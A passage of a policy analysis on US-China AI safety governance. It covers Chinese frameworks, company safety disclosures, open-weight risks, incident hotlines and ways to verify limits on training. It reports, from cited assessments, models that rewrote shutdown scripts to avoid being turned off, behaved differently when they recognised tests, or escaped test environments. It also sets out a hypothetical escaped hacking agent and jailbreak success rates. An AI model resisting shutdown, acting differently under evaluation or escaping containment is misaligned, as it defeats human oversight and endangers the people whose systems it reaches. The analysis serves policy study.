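Enforcement follows the same pattern. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Some of the binding rules protect people rather than the Party, such as the ban on AI partners for minors reported in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. None of them sets a limit on a model's ability to cause a catastrophe.

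Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, say the state will support AI research, improve ethical standards and strengthen risk monitoring. But the amendments create no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese frameworks

The regulator has dealt with larger dangers mainly through advice. Its standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework divides risks into five levels and gives technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. It covers loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the framework isn't binding, but thinks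 it could preview future standards and possibly regulations.

The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says officials issued the framework's first version in 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The domestic result of that initiative, China's main international text on AI, is therefore a set of recommendations that companies may ignore.

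TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) records. Version 3.0 is much more specific about dangerous behaviour. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, hid what they had done when they noticed a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could outrun human control, and calls for research on common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

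The same document makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI. It evidently treats catastrophic risk as one problem among many. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in an earlier report because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

State testers have begun to look at these dangers too. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But companies choose whether to register for CAICT's assessments (described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported on a separate state-led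 benchmark, which addresses more familiar faults such as data leaks and made-up answers.

China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment connects it with more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks. But the association is a network of existing institutions and has no known power to stop a model's release.

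The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) is right that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. But no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a model because it could help someone build a weapon or might escape control. Regulators may do this privately, since they have many informal ways to influence companies, but foreign governments can't see that restraint and so can't give China credit for it.

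### What Chinese companies promise and publish

China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. The pledges date from December 2024 and cover safety teams, testing and transparency. There are no penalties for breaking them, and "transparency" is a vague term.

When the company Zhipu signed the developers' commitments in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the Paris summit the following February. It missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories.

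The best count of what Chinese companies disclose comes from the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 (cited in China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

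These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count starts in 2021, when few models could do much harm, and gives minor releases the same weight as flagship models. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. But a foreign government trying to judge a new Chinese model on launch day would usually have found no published safety test results from its developer.

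Concordia AI's monitoring platform, introduced in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covers 15 developers worldwide and tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, according to AI Safety in China.

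DeepSeek then paid Concordia for a full assessment of one of its own models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia found that the model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

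This is the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese developer will accept outside scrutiny of catastrophic risks, but it is limited. Concordia used DeepSeek's online interface, had no access to the company's internal records, and published its report more than three months after the date in the model's name.

On 3 December DeepSeek also published a policy for deciding what to release. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

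- L1 models are less capable in a risk area than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek may release their weights after a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight models but not the closed frontier. They need further risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek may release them only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety and the company keeps written records.

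DeepSeek says it won't release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. But the first threshold rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, so DeepSeek can then put a more dangerous model of its own in the lowest tier. If every developer used this rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company invites outside experts only when it thinks it necessary.

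Concordia found the August model less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so it would probably have counted as L1. Its weak resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards would not by itself have moved it up a tier.

### Open weights as sharing and as a way to spread risk

China presents open-weight models as a gift. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that he warned about the pace of AI in the same speech. In one sense the models are a gift, since a ministry in Ethiopia, for example, can download one for free and keep using it whatever happens to Ethiopia's relations with Beijing. Security teams can also inspect the models and adapt them for defence.

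However, a government that downloads a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Many of the governments China wants to help would have to rent computing power to run it, or use a much smaller model.

China also benefits from open release. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes it as a way to build a market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that it makes people who build on Chinese technology more favourable to China. The sharing is still real, but these benefits help explain why Beijing has kept this promise so readily.

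American critics make two separate objections to Chinese open-weight models. First, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls their distribution a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China, and its chairmen compare it with the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a user who has downloaded a model can keep it if the supplier cuts off support. Second, the committee warns, more convincingly, that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

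The other objection is that anyone can use a powerful model to do harm. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), from a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems that anyone can download. In Concordia's results, DeepSeek's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get past its safeguards. External guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, but a criminal who downloads the weights doesn't have to install them. TC260 itself warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

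Beijing has so far accepted this risk. Tech Policy Press concludes from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them unacceptably dangerous. There are signs of more caution. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Jamestown expects that China may introduce tiered controls. China also adopted new export controls on AI this autumn, but AI Safety in China judged in October that they were "not the end of open weight".

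Washington's 2025 Action Plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, while the administration has floated a ban on Chinese ones despite protests from American technology companies, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. A US ban would reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but hackers elsewhere could still download them.

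### Aid abroad and military use

China's largest contribution to other countries in AI has been free models. It has also offered training, and promised ten programmes by the end of 2025. The foreign ministry held workshops for officials from developing countries in Shanghai in September 2024 and in Beijing in May 2025, but no public tally found as of 5 December 2026 shows whether China completed all ten programmes.

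The larger pledges Xi made in July run until 2031, so it is too early to judge them. But China's weather service launched the weather-warning system in July 2025, a year before Xi's speech, and gave early versions to Djibouti and Mongolia.

Both armed forces use AI, but little public evidence shows whether they use it prudently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, and the House Homeland Security Committee has an annex on the company and the military's Cyberspace Force. Such evidence shows that the Chinese military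 wants AI, but not who approves a strike.

In a rare public dispute over such limits early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defence officials said they had no plans for either use and objected to a supplier setting the terms. Chinese officials who heard Trump's November promise about human involvement still had reason to ask what it would change.

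### What Washington does while it rejects rules

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

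These acts put the United States at a commercial disadvantage, because they took its leading AI company's best products off the market for almost three weeks while Chinese competitors kept selling theirs. They also show that an American government hostile to regulation could carry out an agreement to delay a dangerous model, if it chose to enter into one.

Bessent has proposed that the US and China exchange testing practices, but the administration will not explain its own practices to Americans. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

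CAISI does much of the technical work. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration dropped "safety" from the name, but its work continued. That year, its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. CAISI also found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

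Binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish how they handle such risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and nine months later he called the department America's guardrail.

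### Promises kept, broken and impossible to judge

| Promise or stated position | Conduct | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2023: manage AI by level of risk | Five levels in a voluntary framework | Partly kept |
| China, 2023: encourage open-source AI | Leading models published with open weights | Kept |
| China, 2024: ten training programmes by the end of 2025 | Some delivered, no public total | Cannot be judged |
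| Zhipu, 2024: publish a risk framework by February 2025 | Missed the date | Broken |
| China, 2023: be prudent with military AI | Mostly secret | Cannot be judged |
| United States, 2025: test models for security risks | CAISI tests American and Chinese models | Kept |
| United States, 2026: voluntary access without licensing | Forced withdrawal of two models | Contradicted in practice |
| United States, 2025 and 2026: accept no binding global rules | Accepted none | Kept |
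| United States, November 2026: keep humans in military decisions | No published text or procedure | Cannot be judged |

The governments already had their own reasons to keep the promises they kept. Chinese companies gain users by releasing open models, and the United States wants to know what Chinese models can do. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which required the largest sacrifice, fulfilled no promise to China. Neither government has yet made a noticeable sacrifice to honour a commitment on AI safety to the other, largely because they have made few such commitments.

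### Whether domestic rules say anything about foreign checks

A sceptic can object that a government's strict control of its own AI companies is weak evidence that it would let foreigners inspect them. China regulates political content more strictly than anything else in AI, and it would never invite Americans to inspect how it does so. The Trump administration held back American models on its own authority, yet it opposed even a three-day UN meeting.

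China and the United States both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which each ratified in 1997. They accepted inspections because other countries did too. A domestic law would not have revealed that willingness in advance, so a government's domestic laws don't always show what it would accept in an international agreement.

Domestic rules matter more for what a government can offer. A regulator can't share the results of a hacking test that no company has to run. If China made its voluntary tests compulsory and required developers to keep the results, it would have results to show a foreign partner. California's reporting rule could serve the same purpose in the United States, unless the federal government succeeds in striking it down.

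Foreign testers already check some models without anyone's consent. American and British government testers have examined Chinese models, and Concordia compared DeepSeek's with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the companies' online interfaces. When a model's weights are open, foreigners can also study the model itself, which Chinese testers cannot do with a closed American model. But a check that begins after the weights are public cannot prevent a dangerous release.

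## Whether an agreement could be checked and a warning answered

Before a developer releases a model, a foreign government knows only what the developer or the developer's government discloses and what it can find out itself. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September depends on each government's willingness to tell the other about incidents. A limit on training would also require ways to check that the other side is complying. Some of these, such as satellites, work now, while others need years of research.

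### What the incident channel needs

A working channel needs a definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting one, staff on duty, a way to confirm that a message is genuine, and a rule on what happens next. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sketches a design. It defines an incident as a single event in which malfunction, tampering, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes problems that build up slowly. The definition contains a threshold, but officials would need worked examples to tell which serious incidents call for a large-scale response.

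Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI provide the American staff, and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration the Chinese staff. Each side would then have both diplomats and people who understand the technology. But the Treasury and Chinese trade officials run the current dialogue, so a Treasury duty officer who received a warning at night would first have to find someone who could assess it.

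Regular practice makes messages easier to confirm. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow send test messages every hour, so they know the line works and what a genuine message looks like. This matters more now that AI can imitate an official's voice. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses another Cold War model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987, and they still operate round the clock. Their staff get practice from routine notices about missiles. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but there is little sign that it changed what Russia did.

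The response to a warning is the least developed part. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* calls for the two governments to agree on notification procedures in advance and review each incident together afterwards. Bessent has said only that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't cover what either side should do after an alert, or resolve the questions about staffing and thresholds that the September texts left open. It is also unclear whether "its models" would include a Chinese open-weight model that criminals were running in a third country.

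### An escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills over a weekend, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into the control network of a Chinese provincial electricity company. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed a real but milder incident, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

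In the Chinese case, a useful warning would depend on four steps:

1. The company notices the escape and tells Washington. California's 15-day reporting deadline shrinks to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but no federal law sets one. If Chinese engineers find the intruder first, Beijing will be deciding how to respond before Washington knows anything.
2. An American official decides whether the event meets the threshold. An intruder in a power grid clearly does. One that only read some statistics, as in Australia, would not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, yet Beijing could easily mistake it for a spy. A better rule would also cover any unauthorised entry into the other country's government or essential systems, whether or not it did damage.
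3. The official convinces China that it was an accident. A spy agency caught in the network would give the same excuse, so the message needs details that Chinese engineers can check in their own records, such as when the agent got in and which accounts it took over. Those details may reveal a software flaw that American spies wanted to keep secret.
4. China acknowledges the message and isolates the affected machines. The company shuts the agent down and confirms that no copies are still running.

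Elmgren and Koh would reserve the channel for technical facts and handle clearly hostile acts by governments through other channels. That is sensible, but in the first hours of an incident, both governments may be unsure whether it is such an act.

There could be much less time if the agent entered a military network. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warned that a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. A channel that relied on a company's report would probably be too slow. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the same group wants a hotline and rules for such cases, including human control over consequential cyberattacks.

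### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence link need 48 hours' notice, so the link would be useless for warning of an escaped AI agent.

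In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's calls to his Chinese counterpart went unanswered, which Lawfare lists as part of a wider Chinese reluctance to use such channels in a crisis. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

China had a grievance each time and refused to talk in protest. It may also have wanted time to agree on a position before anyone spoke for it. But Chinese officers do take calls when they want the information. In October 2020 General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that China typically favours private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried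 about escalation.

An AI warning would be more like Milley's call than Austin's, since the country receiving it would learn something it needed to know. A harder case would be if a Chinese AI agent were loose in an American network and American officials called Beijing for answers during a dispute over Taiwan. A written system would help a little, because a message can arrive even if nobody is willing to talk. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) proposes a "non-conversation channel" and designated crisis managers, among other measures, for the two countries, which have had nine major political-military crises since 1949.

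Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that regular contact would help too. Godek and Elmgren take the two militaries' long-running talks on safety at sea as their model. Those talks are a mixed precedent, because China broke them off, along with other channels, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal for the channel, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That may make the channel easier to set up, but either side could still ignore it in anger.

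### How to check a limit on training

A limit on training requires much more of both governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four questions: whether developers did what they declared, whether the declared work followed the rules, whether known data centres are doing anything undeclared, and whether there are data centres that nobody has declared. A cheater will exploit whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking, so checking one very well cannot make up for checking another poorly.

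| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | New chips that go astray | Chips sold earlier or smuggled | Who owns how much compute | Needs engineering work |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Chips outside their declared area | What the chips are doing | Data centre locations | Needs engineering work |
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | Locations and electricity use | Usable now |
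| Monitoring inside data centres | Undeclared or falsely described training | Small amounts of compute | Model weights and code, unless well protected | Needs years of research |
| Inspections | Tampering and extra chips at known sites | Hidden sites and activity between visits | Hardware and security arrangements | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that many people know about | A small, loyal team | Whatever staff disclose | Usable at short notice |
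| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Impossible to know in advance | The spying country's sources, if it shows its evidence | In use now |

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also have to enter the factories that make Huawei's chips.

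Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Some of these are presumably chips smuggled into China, whose owners would be unlikely to declare them without an amnesty.

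**Locating chips.** A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer, then timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the signal goes there and back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that the main obstacle is political.

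**Finding hidden sites.** A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records narrow the search, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady demand.

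These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They expect detecting hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted size of a training run falls.

### Confirming what a data centre is running

Even after inspectors locate the chips, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this. Chips could sign a record of their own work. Separate devices could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Sensors could also measure power use, which inspectors could compare with the work the company declared.

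Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and check whether the results roughly match. They would use a small computing cluster in a secure building. The inspectors would control the machines, and the company's government would control what left the building, perhaps allowing only a "pass" or "fail", so that the inspectors could confirm a claim without taking the model.

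None of this is ready for use between rivals. Poorly funded researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s found to be insecure would cost about $120 billion at 2023 prices. Separate devices avoid some of these problems, but engineers might have to make and install millions of them, and each country would need to be sure they weren't spying on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that records traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to compare these records with the rules.

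Cruder methods work only if operators are honest. Ansari reports that software could recognise AI training from power use and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its work. Chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, which means 2032 at the earliest if developers started today.

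Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, because inspectors with permanent access could cut the power if they couldn't tell what was running. That would solve the technical problem but make an agreement politically harder to reach. Neither government has offered foreigners that kind of access to its best laboratories.

Research funding is also small. Baker and colleagues mention 2024 grants of $4.1 million for one leading family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware the next year. Governments could spend far more without first agreeing to any limit, and they would then know much better which limits they could verify.

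### Insiders and spies

Building a leading model has usually taken hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, and rewarding accurate reports. Interviews could also expose a lie if employees' accounts didn't match.

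Such a programme would be very difficult in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could go to prison for espionage. American employees on a classified project would also risk prosecution. An agreement would therefore have to oblige both countries to protect people who reported violations, and potential informants would have to believe the promise. Also, as AI does more of the work of building its successors, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

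Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may have to reveal how it knows about a hidden site to be believed, and it may lose the source by doing so. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear evidence in stages, starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, then a temporary shutdown. The request for an explanation could go through the incident channel.

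### Smaller runs and better methods

Whether inspectors can enforce a limit depends largely on how strict it is. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ operations, the figure in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, to 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

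| H100 chips or equivalent | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost impossible from outside | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible unless disguised | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |

A cheat could break the stricter limit with chips that fit in one container. Breaking the looser one within a year would take a site of nearly 100,000 chips, which inspectors would have a good chance of finding. But the looser limit would allow much more powerful models.

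Better algorithms will make this worse. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. By then the loose limit would permit far more dangerous models than intended, and the strict one would be as hard to enforce as it is now. Ansari adds that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Anyone who could do this with larger models could cheat without needing one big site.

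A developer can also build a more capable model without a large new training run, by distilling a stronger model, adapting an existing one or giving a model more computing time to answer each question. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could keep developers from reaching a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar models.

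The draft treaty would restrict research, which could slow the improvement in methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready and others may be undesirable. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre because people can develop ideas without a dedicated facility, although testing them at scale still takes chips. The checks would also intrude on ordinary scientists, so they would probably have to be limited to a short list of experiments.

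### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. The agreement included very little verification. The two sides set up a ministerial dialogue and agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases, but not on inspections. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so an accuser had to show both who had taken the files and what the thief meant to do with them.

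The best-known data on Chinese hacking after the pledge came from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it linked to China. In June 2016 it reported that these groups were actively breaking into fewer than ten networks a month, down from about 60 in early 2013. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption in them. Washington also threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. Another security company, CrowdStrike, saw attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies in the first weeks after the pledge.

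In July 2018 American counterintelligence officials still put the volume of Chinese activity well below its earlier level. That November a senior National Security Agency official accused China of breaking the pledge. In December the Justice Department charged two men over a hacking campaign that it said had hit more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies between 2006 and 2018. It also said the campaign had links to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. If the accusations were right, some theft continued throughout, probably by more careful hackers who were harder to count.

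The 2015 pledge probably helped keep the number of attacks down for two or three years, but the data can't separate its effect from those of the criminal charges, the sanctions threat and the military reforms. It was also easier to check than a limit on training would be, because hacking victims can find traces in their own networks and hire experts to investigate, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing on anyone else's computers. The incident channel is closer to the pledge in this respect. If an agent escapes from one country into the other's systems and the first country's government says nothing, the victims may well find out, and each such discovery would show how far to trust the channel.
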